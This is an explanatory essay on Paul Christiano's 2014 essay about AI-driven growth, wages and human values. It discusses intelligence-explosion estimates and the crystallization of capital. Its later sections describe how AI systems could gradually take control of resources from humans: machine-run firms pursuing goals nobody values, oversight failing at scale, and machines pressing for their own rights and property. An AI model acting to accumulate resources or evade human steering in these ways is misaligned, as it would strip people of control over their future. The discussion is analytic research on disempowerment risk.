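# Paul Christiano's "Three impacts of machine intelligence": growth, control of resources and values

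## The essay and the three claims it separates

*Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), a short essay by the American computer scientist Paul Christiano, is about what would change if machines could do everything a human can do, as well as a human can. Here, "machine intelligence" and "human-level AI" both mean machines with that ability. Christiano thought three effects would be larger than any others. Economic growth would speed up, human wages would fall, and human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future. He expected people to gain, on the whole, from the faster growth and even from the end of most paid work, but he worried that society might end up in a state nobody had wanted.

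Christiano was then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. In a March 2014 interview, *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, Stafforini introduced him as a researcher in algorithms and quantum computing who also wrote about doing good, "with a focus on the far future". Christiano advised 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives altruists career advice, and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to his website, his main work became alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what the people they act for want, only later, at OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and the US AI Safety Institute.

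The essay appeared on Rational Altruist, a blog Christiano started in 2013 to write about effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. The blog's posts are abstract and rather dry. *The value of prosperity* (Christiano, 2013), for example, is about what would follow if everyone's real income rose by 1 percent. AI was one of several topics the blog covered.

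Christiano posted the essay on August 23, 2014. The reprint on effectivealtruism.org is dated August 23, 2013, probably because somebody mistyped the year when copying the text. The essay can't date from 2013, because Christiano remarks that "Humans Need Not Apply" had been making the rounds recently, and CGP Grey released that YouTube video, which likens human workers to horses after the arrival of the car, in August 2014.

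Christiano also gives different odds of human-level AI arriving in his lifetime, more than 1 in 5 in the reprint and more than 1 in 4 in the version he posted on Medium. The difference matters little because his predictions are about what happens if and when such machines exist. On wages, he says outright that he is not predicting anything soon.

### What each claim says

The first claim is that "Growth will accelerate, probably very significantly." Christiano expects growth rates to rise at least tenfold, and probably further, until resources run short. World output growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while at 30 percent it doubles in under three. He also says that the last 200 years saw more change than the ten thousand years before the common era, and that some future four-year period may see more than the last 200 years. Both comparisons involve a ratio of fifty to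 one, so the future compression he describes is the same size as one that has already happened.

The next claim is "Human wages will fall, probably very far." Most people would not work at all. Those who did would mostly serve other people in roles where the customer wants a human, and would add little to the economy's total output. In Christiano's optimistic version, people would still receive wealth, mainly because they own some of the machines. Nearly all income would then go to owners of machines, land and other assets, a portion called the capital share. He writes that "hopefully" humans will stay relatively rich in absolute terms, but whether they do depends on who owns these assets.

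One of the three impacts in Christiano's August essay is on wages, the market value of human work. A common summary replaces wages with "the distribution of power", an idea from an earlier post, Christiano (2014), *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, published on May 14. There he argued that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives could have very long-lasting consequences. The two ideas are related, since people who can no longer earn must live on what they own or receive, but the claim about wages is narrower.

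The third claim is "Human values won't be the only thing shaping the future." Christiano holds that people trying to get what they want are currently almost the only force that pushes the future in a consistent direction. Asteroids and drifting continents also shape the world, but they have no aim. He thinks automated decision-making could add other forces that do, and he lists several possibilities: machines might make decisions in the service of human interests, share human values, have different values that are still worthwhile, or push society in directions that people find uninteresting or worse. The heading is stronger than his argument, which is that AI creates a serious chance that human values won't be the only influence. He leaves open the possibility that machines will only ever serve human interests, in which case human values would still be the only thing shaping the future.

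His verdicts on the three differ in almost every respect.

| Claim | How likely | Effect on human welfare | Could coordination prevent it? | Long-run importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth accelerates | Relatively likely | Significant and positive | Very unlikely; the effort would be unprecedented and costly | Lower |
| Wages fall | Relatively likely; the "most robust" of the three | Significant and positive, on balance | Unlikely; it would mean giving up the benefits of machine labor | Lower |
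| Human values lose their monopoly | More speculative | Probably negative | More likely, and at a smaller cost in welfare | Highest |

### Why Christiano wanted them apart

Christiano wrote that he wanted to collect these thoughts in one place and to encourage discussions that treat each impact separately. The table supports treating them separately, because the question of whether advanced AI would be good or bad contains at least three questions, and evidence for one answer does little to support the others. Records of past output help assess the claim about growth, and theories of the labor market help assess the claim about wages. The claim about values rests on what Christiano himself calls "pretty speculative abstractions".

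The claims can also come true separately. In a world of rich, idle people whose machines faithfully carry out their wishes, growth has soared and wages have collapsed, but the direction of society still depends only on human values. If machines replaced every worker while shortages of energy and land limited output, wages could fall without growth accelerating much.

Separating the claims also matters for policy. Christiano argues that stopping fast growth would require governments to solve an unprecedented coordination problem and impose large losses on people now alive. He points out that states struggle to act together even on environmental policy, where the harm is clearer and the sacrifice smaller. Regulating which values machines pursue would require much less sacrifice. He therefore thought people had the best chance of preventing the outcome he most wanted to avoid, whether through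 politics or agreement among researchers.

Christiano claimed little originality. He notes that the ideas about growth and wages feature prominently in the work of Robin Hanson, an economist who had speculated about an economy in which emulations, or software copies of human brains, do the work people do now. He picked up many of the supporting points from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, and considered most of them much older than either man's work.

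Christiano thought very fast progress was plausible but judged that none of his three changes was likely to come in discrete jumps. Many discussions of AI at the time centered on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Growth, however, had been accelerating for most of history. He expected wages to start falling, probably unequally, long before everyone became unemployable. Firms already controlled resources and made decisions in ways that no individual human would. If he was right, each trend should be visible well before machines reach human level, which makes the essay easier to test than most forecasts of its kind.

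### Speed and direction

Christiano ranks the most speculative of the three claims as the most important because of a view he had been working out on the blog since 2013. He held that faster progress changes when society reaches its long-run condition but does little to change what that condition is. This is the theme of Christiano (2013), *How useful is "Progress"?*. In discussion with readers that year, he explained it by splitting the effect of any action into a part that moves the world further along its current path and a part that pushes it onto a different one. He argued that the second part will typically matter far more to someone who cares about people equally whenever they live.

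The fullest statement came less than two months after the essay, in an October 2014 post called *On Progress and Prosperity*. Christiano responds there to the familiar argument that because science, technology and economic growth have made life much better so far, adding to them must be very valuable. He accepts the history but replies that we know why progress and welfare have gone together. Better technology improves life when it arrives and also leads to better technology later. Given that explanation, the historical correlation provides no further reason for optimism, and we can ask whether the mechanism will keep working forever.

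Speeding up progress can't make the future richer indefinitely, because growth has limits. Christiano borrows an illustration from Hanson in which growth continues at 1 percent of its current rate for 1 percent of the sun's remaining life. If the current rate is 3 percent a year and the sun has five billion years left, output would multiply by a number more than 6,000 digits long, while the number of atoms in the galaxy has about 70 digits. Christiano's own figure, that each atom would need to be worth some 10^140 times modern society, is if anything far too low. At some point progress slows to almost nothing, and distant descendants live in what he calls a "saturated" world. Faster progress would bring that world sooner. For example, replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened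 a hundred years early.

If civilization settles at a level worth V per year and stays there for T years, bringing everything forward by one year, with the end date fixed, adds about one year at that level, or V. Reducing the chance of losing that whole future by a probability p adds p × T × V. The two are equal when p is 1/T, so if the future lasts a billion years, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of losing it is worth as much as a year's head start for the entire world. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose article *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) takes up the same question, has pointed out that the plateau argument does not make a head start worthless. An extra year of a vast civilization could be worth a great deal. It is worth less than reducing risk when the future is long enough, because its value does not grow with the length of the future as the value of reducing risk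 does.

All this depends on Christiano's stated moral premise that the welfare of future people is nearly as valuable as that of people alive today. For anyone concerned only with the next hundred years, or perhaps even the next five hundred, he thinks the ordinary case for progress is correct and should dominate. Because he also counts later generations, he could call faster growth significantly good for people and still rank it below the question of values. He found the position uncomfortable, and its unpopularity made him hesitate. Others around him shared it. In *Influencing the Far Future*, 80,000 Hours called shifting everything forward in time "essentially morally neutral" and listed extinction and changes in a civilization's values among the few things that could make a difference for millions of years.

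The main objection is that the speed of progress can change the risks along the way. Christiano's own numbers partly support it. Natural hazards such as asteroids occur at a rate that doesn't depend on progress, so a society that develops a year faster faces one year less of them before it can protect itself. When a reader pressed him, Christiano put the annual chance of catastrophe from natural disasters and alien contact together at less than 0.01 percent. That is small, but reducing risk by even one in a hundred thousand would be worth ten thousand times as much as the one-year head start in the calculation above. Any long-run value of speed must therefore come almost entirely from its effect on risk. Christiano answered that general progress is an expensive way to reduce natural risk. Cutting that risk by 1 percent for a year does about as much good as making all progress 1 percent faster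 for a year, and the world spends vastly less on reducing natural risk than on progress.

Risks that people create are harder to settle, and he thought these were much larger. He started from the view that progress brings the dangers forward almost as fast as the means of coping with them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more hopeful. In a 2013 post now on the blog of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he argued that faster development improves humanity's odds of an extremely bright future. A few months later, Brian Tomasik reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He warned that fast development could produce extremely powerful tools, especially AI, before society had worked out how to use them well.

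Christiano's best contribution to this dispute is to distinguish being rich from getting rich quickly. A wealthier society may well handle dangers better, but a society at a given stage of development will have the same wealth however long it took to get there. Speed itself helps only if a society that reaches that stage sooner is better prepared when it arrives, and he thought history offered very little evidence either way. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) records his view that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this, such as the possibility that AI might help with other threats to humanity's survival. He was highly uncertain about the net effect.

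The argument is strongest if everything speeds up together, but growth driven by AI would probably be uneven. Machines could multiply the pace of research and production while elections, court cases and raising children took as long as before. The 80,000 Hours article includes a version of this worry, which is that more economic activity per generation could do harm if the gradual turnover of generations improves society. In that case, the acceleration Christiano welcomed would directly affect the outcome he feared, because people would have less time, relative to the pace of their machines, to decide which values those machines should serve.

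## Faster growth and falling wages

If world output grew at 30 percent a year, it would be about 700 times larger after 25 years. The essay has three arguments for expecting growth this fast once machines reach human level: AI could do research, machines could build more machines, and growth has sped up by this much before.

### Automated research

Suppose a year of human effort halves the cost of some kind of computing, and AI then takes over the work. In the simplest version, which Christiano calls "stereotyped", the next halving takes six months because the same budget now buys twice as much research. The one after that takes three months, then six weeks. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... adds up to 12 months, so an endless series of halvings fits into one year. After ten of them, the cost is about a thousandth of what it was when AI took over, and all the remaining halvings together take less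 than nine hours.

Christiano thought reality was very unlikely to be this simple. Improvements get harder to find. Lower costs also don't make AI researchers faster, since halving the cost of one lets a lab run two for the same money, but each still thinks at the same speed. He expected these problems to end the acceleration only once AI was very far past human level.

A single number, r, adds diminishing returns to the story. Suppose each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency r times. Doubling efficiency once then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 2 that factor is about 0.71, and the doublings keep getting shorter. At r = 1 they all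 take equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. At r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the last, so growth slows. The stereotyped story is the extreme case where r is infinite and ideas never get harder to find.

Estimates of r for AI software are mostly a little above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), compared the growth of published papers with the growth of efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval is entirely above 1 only for language models, and the widest of the three intervals runs from 0.38 to 2.71. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation and growth from the research group Epoch AI, uses 1.25.

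In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what such values would mean if AI did all AI research and nothing else slowed progress. They start from software efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, a feature of such estimates that Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If the pace only doubled and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years instead of about a year and a half.

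The more serious problem is that researchers need computers for experiments, and automation can multiply the researchers without adding chips. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of AI research spending goes to compute. In a standard model where extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute, multiplying only the researchers then has a third of the effect. This lowers every estimate of r in their three fields to between 0.4 and 0.63. Because these values are below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8.

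How much compute matters depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that researchers could readily substitute for compute if the growing size of frontier experiments is ignored, but hardly at all if it is taken into account. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a middle case in which even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. That limit would rule out the infinite speeds of the stereotyped story but still allow a tenfold acceleration.

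Some research also has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Standard growth models leave this out. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If they lag somewhat, an explosion still comes but takes longer, and if they lag badly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Few people have studied which of these cases applies to AI. Training a frontier model can already take three months or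 more, as Chan and colleagues point out, and that is hard to reconcile with doublings that start at 4.5 months and get shorter.

A note from METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reviews possible shortages of data, compute and experiments. It finds none of the evidence for these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That conclusion seems right, and it is weaker than Christiano's "quite plausible".

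### Machines that build machines

Christiano argues that growth could speed up even if technology stopped improving, because it would no longer depend on people having children. Today a country that doubles its factories without doubling its workers gets much less than double the output, and new workers take about twenty years to raise. Once machines can do all the work, including making more machines, the factories and the workforce can double together. Suppose $100,000 worth of robots, factories and power plants produces $30,000 worth of the same equipment each year, after subtracting repairs and everything people consume. The stock then grows 30 percent a year.

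Trammell's objection does not apply here, because a second identical robot factory doubles the number of robots made, whereas a second copy of a research paper adds little value.

The limits are instead physical, because machines need land, minerals and energy, although Christiano notes that an economy of machines would depend less on the living environment than ours does. Getting started is also hard. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say the boost to the wider economy depends on using abundant machine intelligence throughout it, and Chan and colleagues note that supply chains, laboratory experiments and regulation would take time even for superhuman AI. Robots also still need to improve. Running a mine is much harder than folding laundry, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate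 what we should do next*, that he expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

### The historical record

By the essay's figures, the economy took more than 1,500 years to double around ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. Another tenfold speedup would cut the doubling time to 18 months, or growth of nearly 60 percent a year.

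This pattern is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. In the data Christiano used, the growth rate would take about 40 years to double at the current pace, and each further doubling would take half as long as the one before. These times (40 + 20 + 10 + ...) add up to 80 years, so the curve reaches infinity before the end of this century.

Christiano put little weight on the date and concluded only that much faster growth should not surprise us. Even that conclusion needs some care, because output figures for the distant past are largely guesses from population estimates, and growth stopped accelerating around 1950. He suggested that this may be a pause like earlier ones, but a common explanation implies a more lasting change. For most of history, richer societies had more children, more people had more ideas, and more ideas made societies richer. This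 loop broke when birth rates fell. If so, the old trend gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate without AI, but it does give a reason to expect acceleration with AI, because extra output could again pay for extra researchers. The historical argument then depends on the research argument and adds less to it than it seems to.

### Why are long-term interest rates so low?

One reader of the essay agreed with its forecasts but could not reconcile them with the bond market. Thirty-year US government bonds paid so little that investors apparently expected decades of slow growth. People who expect to be far richer later have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise well before the boom. In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate. If impatience is 1 percent, 3 percent growth gives a rate of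 4 percent, and 30 percent growth gives a rate of 31 percent. Long bonds lose much of their value when rates rise sharply. A 30-year bond that pays everything at the end would lose almost 70 percent of its value if its real rate went from 1 to 5 percent.

Someone replied that the market puts little probability on an AI boom, and that this tells us little new. Traders get almost no feedback on thirty-year forecasts, and betting on one ties up money for decades, so bond prices mostly reflect what educated people already expect about growth. The person replying had bet against 30-year US debt, but only as a very small part of a portfolio built around an AI boom. Someone then objected that most of the value of stocks also comes from profits more than ten years away, so if markets can't price the distant future, they can't price anything. The answer was that investors may be good at comparing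 companies, because next year's profits soon show whether they were right, but still misjudge the level of the whole market.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the full case in a January 2023 post, which became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that an approaching catastrophe should raise rates too, since people who expect the world to end have no reason to save. Low real rates over 30 to 50 years therefore mean either that transformative AI is far off or that investors badly underestimate it. Some critics reply that an investor who foresees the boom can't benefit from betting on it, because by the time the bet pays off the investor will be either dead or too rich for the extra money to matter. Halperin answers that such an investor can borrow cheaply today, profit if rates rise before transformative AI arrives, and never have to repay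 the loan if the world ends.

Halperin limits the argument to "something close to a 10x increase in growth; or death", which is the size of change Christiano had in mind. It is a decent argument about timing, but Christiano's claim is about what happens once machines can do everything people can. Investors can think that day is distant without doubting what he says would follow.

### A gradualist with short timelines

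Christiano defended the essay's gradual view of change again in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubled within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls him the "holder of the gradualist torch".

His 2026 forecasts sound quite different. In a November interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the six months after full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.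 That would be about eighteen times the average pace since 2017. He was extremely uncertain when full automation would come and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

Gradual change can be fast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling is somewhat shorter than the last, with no sudden jump, yet the pace rises tenfold in 17 months. Christiano's gradualism also included the idea that the economy would give plenty of warning, and that part is now in doubt. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but that it may master AI research early, because a computer can check many of the results, as in mathematics, and then use that research to become good at the rest. Superintelligence could then arrive while world output was still growing at its usual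 few percent a year, so the four-year doubling might not come first.

Christiano himself made the comparison with mathematics in a November lecture. He argued that AI had brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had seen, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He granted that machine learning is "messier" and faces more compute bottlenecks.

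Those bottlenecks are a large part of why others expect slower progress. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that software improvements alone will set off an explosion within three years, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which better algorithms come from spending more on compute, which rules out such an explosion. In that model, AI progress slows if compute growth slows. Erdil's estimate seems easier to defend than Kokotajlo's because r is so close to 1 and so sensitive to the role of compute, but even a 10 to 20 percent chance is worrying.

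### Why wages would fall

Christiano spent little time on wages, because the argument that they will fall is short. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine can do the job just as well for $5 an hour, including hardware and electricity. An employer who can get the machine has no reason to pay a person more than $5 an hour. If the machine's cost drops to 50 cents an hour, the most the bookkeeper can earn for that work also drops to 50 cents, and few people could live on that.

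Until that point, machines can raise wages. A machine complements workers if it makes their labor more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does their work. Carriages, for example, complemented horses because they needed something to pull them, but engines later substituted for the horses. Christiano expects wages to fall for many kinds of workers and rise for those who still complement the machines, but he expects this second group to shrink until nobody is left in it.

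The usual reply is that even a machine that is better than people at everything can't do everything at once, so it makes sense to leave people the jobs where its lead is smallest. This argument from comparative advantage is correct, but it guarantees people only some work at some wage. How high the wage can go depends on how scarce the machines are. If an hour of compute can do either an hour of bookkeeping or research worth $60, using it for bookkeeping means giving up the research, so a human bookkeeper can charge up to $60 an hour. Once companies have built so many chips that an extra hour of compute spent on research is worth only $2, the bookkeeper can charge at most $2. Scarce compute could keep wages up for a long time, but high compute prices also give companies a reason to build more. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches the same result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model,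 as compute expands, wages settle at the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, and labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero.

Demand for human service is a better objection. If a customer wants a human priest or a human violinist, no machine can do the same job, so the ceiling on wages disappears. Such work could pay well even if Christiano is right that it would add little to total output. In an economy that produces 100, workers might be paid 60. If machines raise output to 10,000 and people spend 1 percent of that on human services, the workers get 100, so their pay rises even though their share of income falls from 60 percent to 1 percent. For wages to fall "very far", customers must mostly not mind whether a person or a machine serves them, or those who do mind must have little to spend, which depends on who owns the machines. A fall in labor's share therefore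 looks more likely than a fall in wages.

Present employment figures can neither confirm nor refute Christiano's claim about wages, because it concerns a world where machines can do everything people do. His prediction that wages would start falling earlier is easier to check, but it is consistent with both an office worker failing to find a job and an electrician's pay rising because data centers need wiring. Only a fall in pay across most occupations, or the absence of one as AI takes over more of the work, would be strong evidence of whether he was right.

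## Who controls resources, and in the service of which values

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. In his May 2014 post on capital, Christiano explained why human-level AI might change this.

### A model of capital and control

Christiano starts from a model that he admits does not fit the facts. In it, people use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls this year's resources also controls what they produce. He is interested in which values control resources, rather than which people, and he says that values control a resource when people or machines use it to serve those values. Examples include concern for everyone's welfare and Barack Obama's self-interest. If everybody invested everything, total resources would grow while each value's share stayed the same. If some people prefer to spend,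 the share controlled by patient values grows until it includes nearly everything, and then the shares stabilize.

Patience makes a large difference to an owner's share of wealth. Suppose an owner with 1 percent of the world's wealth earns a return of 10 percent a year and reinvests all of it, while everyone else earns the same return but spends half. The owner's wealth grows 10 percent a year and everyone else's grows 5 percent. After 50 years the owner has about 9 percent of the total, and after 100 years 51 percent.

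Christiano gives four reasons why we don't see this today. They mostly come from the fact that people are the world's most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation of people.

People's values change over time. If 1 percent of people share my values, the next generation may not have the same share. Parents and teachers influence the young unpredictably, and adults change their minds too. The owners of AI systems could probably, in time, choose their machines' values directly. If 1 percent of all machines served my values, then 1 percent of the machines built by that generation could serve them too.

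Most income today also goes to workers. With a capital share of 30 percent, someone who owns 1 percent of the world's capital receives 0.3 percent of the world's income from it. Once machines do all the work, the same person owns 1 percent of the machines and receives 1 percent of the income. This fits Restrepo's result that labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, whatever happens to wages.

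But wages explain less than Christiano suggests. If the world invests a quarter of its income and this owner invests their whole 0.3 percent of that income, they make 1.2 percent of all new investment, so their share of capital would rise slowly even now. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes another effect that slows the owner's gains. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. Full automation removes this effect, because the owner can also build machines to do the workers' part.

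Taxes are the next obstacle, since governments would probably take much of such a fortune. Christiano answers that some states may give machines political rights, because machines may be as persuasive and sympathetic as people. If a state then divided all wealth equally among its human and machine citizens, and 1 percent of those citizens shared my values, my values would still control 1 percent of the wealth. This fails if only humans vote and receive the money. Existing voters would also have good reason to refuse a system that lets the rich manufacture voters.

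Finally, owners die, and it is hard to find managers who share their values exactly. With AI, an owner might design a manager that does. Once technology stopped changing much, the same manager, or copies of it, could keep the job indefinitely.

### Would influence crystallize?

If AI reverses all four, the distribution of influence over the future could become fixed for a very long time. Christiano called this the crystallization of influence and considered it "plausible though very far from certain". He made a similar point in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the distribution of values can be "sticky" because anything that pursues a goal can entrench itself and become hard to remove, as humans have.

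Trammell and Patel reach a similar result from economics. They describe a fully automated world in which everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. The Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95, where 0 means that all incomes are equal and 1 means that one person gets all the income. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, so inequality would probably keep growing. Nearly everything would end up with the most patient of those who were richest at the start, or with their heirs.

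Capital owners have lost power before. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and ran the government. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their influence, in many countries without any violence. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects the same to happen to human owners in an AI economy. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and most of the growth went to newcomers. Aristocrats could not have kept up just by investing in everything, because many of the fastest-growing firms were new and needed little outside money.

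Small losses also compound. If the existing owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold half of their original share after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, which Millidge thinks is closer to what happens in practice, they have a thousandth left after ten.

Christiano considered such losses in 2014. If the lost wealth is destroyed, everyone grows more slowly and the shares don't change. If it goes to whoever gets lucky, an owner can buy a proportional stake in the lucky ones. Buying a stake in people sounds odd, but Trammell and Patel say much the same about company founders. They argue that new fortunes displace old ones today partly because nobody owns the founders, and that this will stop "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". The aristocracy is therefore a poor guide to a world in which humans own every machine,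 but a much better one if some machines own themselves, because those machines' gains would not go back to any human investor.

Taxation could undo crystallization if governments cooperated. Trammell and Patel think a steep, global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Voters might accept it more readily than today, since people would no longer get rich through hard work. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes, and higher returns would speed up the shift. If an investor holds equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, all new investment might go to the other. The low-tax country would then hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after most of a decade at a return of 5 percent a year, but in less than a year at 100 percent. The country that attracted the most capital might soon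 outgrow the rest of the world combined, and nobody could then force it to cooperate.

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that most resources are "just sitting around unclaimed", so a country ten years ahead in technology would probably expand into space first and claim more of the resources there. A short technological lead might then matter more than a large share of today's wealth.

All of this assumes that somebody enforces property rights. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, thinks economists take this too much for granted. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), he points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that communist and colonial regimes have shown how much property rights depend on power. A war or a revolution could wipe out the fortunes that Trammell and Patel expect to last forever.

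That is a good reason to doubt that today's rich will own the future, but a weaker reason to doubt crystallization. A government that seized every factory with robot soldiers would replace one distribution of influence with another, and it would be better able than any earlier government to make the new one last. Influence would keep shifting only if upheavals kept happening, and AI could make them rarer. I wouldn't predict any particular winner, but it seems quite likely that somebody's advantage would last much longer than advantages do now.

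### PepsiCo without people

In the capital model, the values that prevail need not be human. Christiano's greatest worry in May 2014 was that much of the influence might pass to machines with alien values before its distribution became fixed. Even without a catastrophe, the world could end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "whimper", with its potential permanently and severely reduced. The third claim in the August essay is about how this could happen.

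Christiano begins with a reason for optimism. People want their children to prosper and their buildings to stay up, and they act to make these things happen, while almost nothing else steers the future. As people become more capable, their deliberate actions count for more, so if humanity survives, the world should come to look roughly the way people want. He counts people's wish for a rich and diverse future and their concern for other living things as part of what they want. But the same reasoning applies to a machine whose only goal is to copy itself, which would steer the future just as steadily toward a universe full of copies.

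Companies are a weak early form of something similar. An organization can pursue a goal that no human shares, campaign to change the law and develop technology that helps it. Christiano writes that it would be surprising if PepsiCo controlled 30 percent of the world's resources in pursuit of a mission that no human cared about. The reason this doesn't happen, he argues, is that PepsiCo is "just a bunch of humans working together", and the law obliges them to act in the interest of other humans.

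Automated management would remove the humans and leave only the law to constrain a company. A PepsiCo run by machines to maximize profit could still be useful, because it would have to sell things people wanted. But profit is valuable only for what people do with it. At present it goes to human owners, who spend it on things they care about. If the company kept its profit and used it to make more, a growing share of the world's resources would serve a goal that nobody values for its own sake. Society could require PepsiCo to seek profit only where this benefits people. Christiano thought that sounded complicated and declined to predict whether it would happen.

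Christiano expected AIs left to act on their own to outnumber and outperform those under close human management. He asks us to imagine 7 billion humans in charge of the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, or a thousand each. In an eight-hour day, a person could give each worker 29 seconds. With 70 trillion workers, that falls to three seconds, and by then the machines would also be much better than people at planning.

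The arithmetic rules out close management, but people could still delegate. The head of a company with 300,000 employees can't watch them all, and relies on layers of managers. In an automated company those layers would be machines too, so human control would depend on whether each layer passed on what the people at the top wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a modern version of this worry. Without good ways to check the work of AI systems and to hold somebody liable for it, the economy could drift toward a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control dwindles.

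Christiano also doubted that people would try very hard to prevent this. He thought most people don't much care whether the agents that hold resources in the distant future share their values. Machines could have a plausible case for the same moral standing as people, and could argue it well. An increasingly tolerant society might hesitate to take their property or restrict their values.

### Could machine values be worthwhile?

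Perhaps people would be right not to mind losing power to machines. In a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter agreed that humanity will probably lose power but said this isn't necessarily bad if it happens peacefully. On this view, people's discomfort comes from loyalty to their own species. Christiano allows for the possibility that losing power would not be bad, since his essay includes machines with "other worthwhile values" among the potential outcomes. By 2018 he had written a post on when an AI that does not share our goals would be morally valuable.

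What a machine is owed and what it wants are separate questions. A machine might deserve protection because it can suffer, yet want nothing except copies of itself. Another might feel nothing and still run a world full of happy people. A good argument for giving machines rights therefore doesn't show that they should decide what most of the world's resources are used for.

Christiano responded to the tolerant view by arguing that tolerance is itself one of our preferences, and that we should not expect machines to share it automatically, any more than bacteria or corporations do. He was also pessimistic because he feared that people would give machines goals that were easy to specify and useful at the time. Such goals would be worth pursuing for their own sake only by luck.

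### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the PepsiCo argument to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Even a dictatorship has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them reasonably content if it needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, every government could be in that position.

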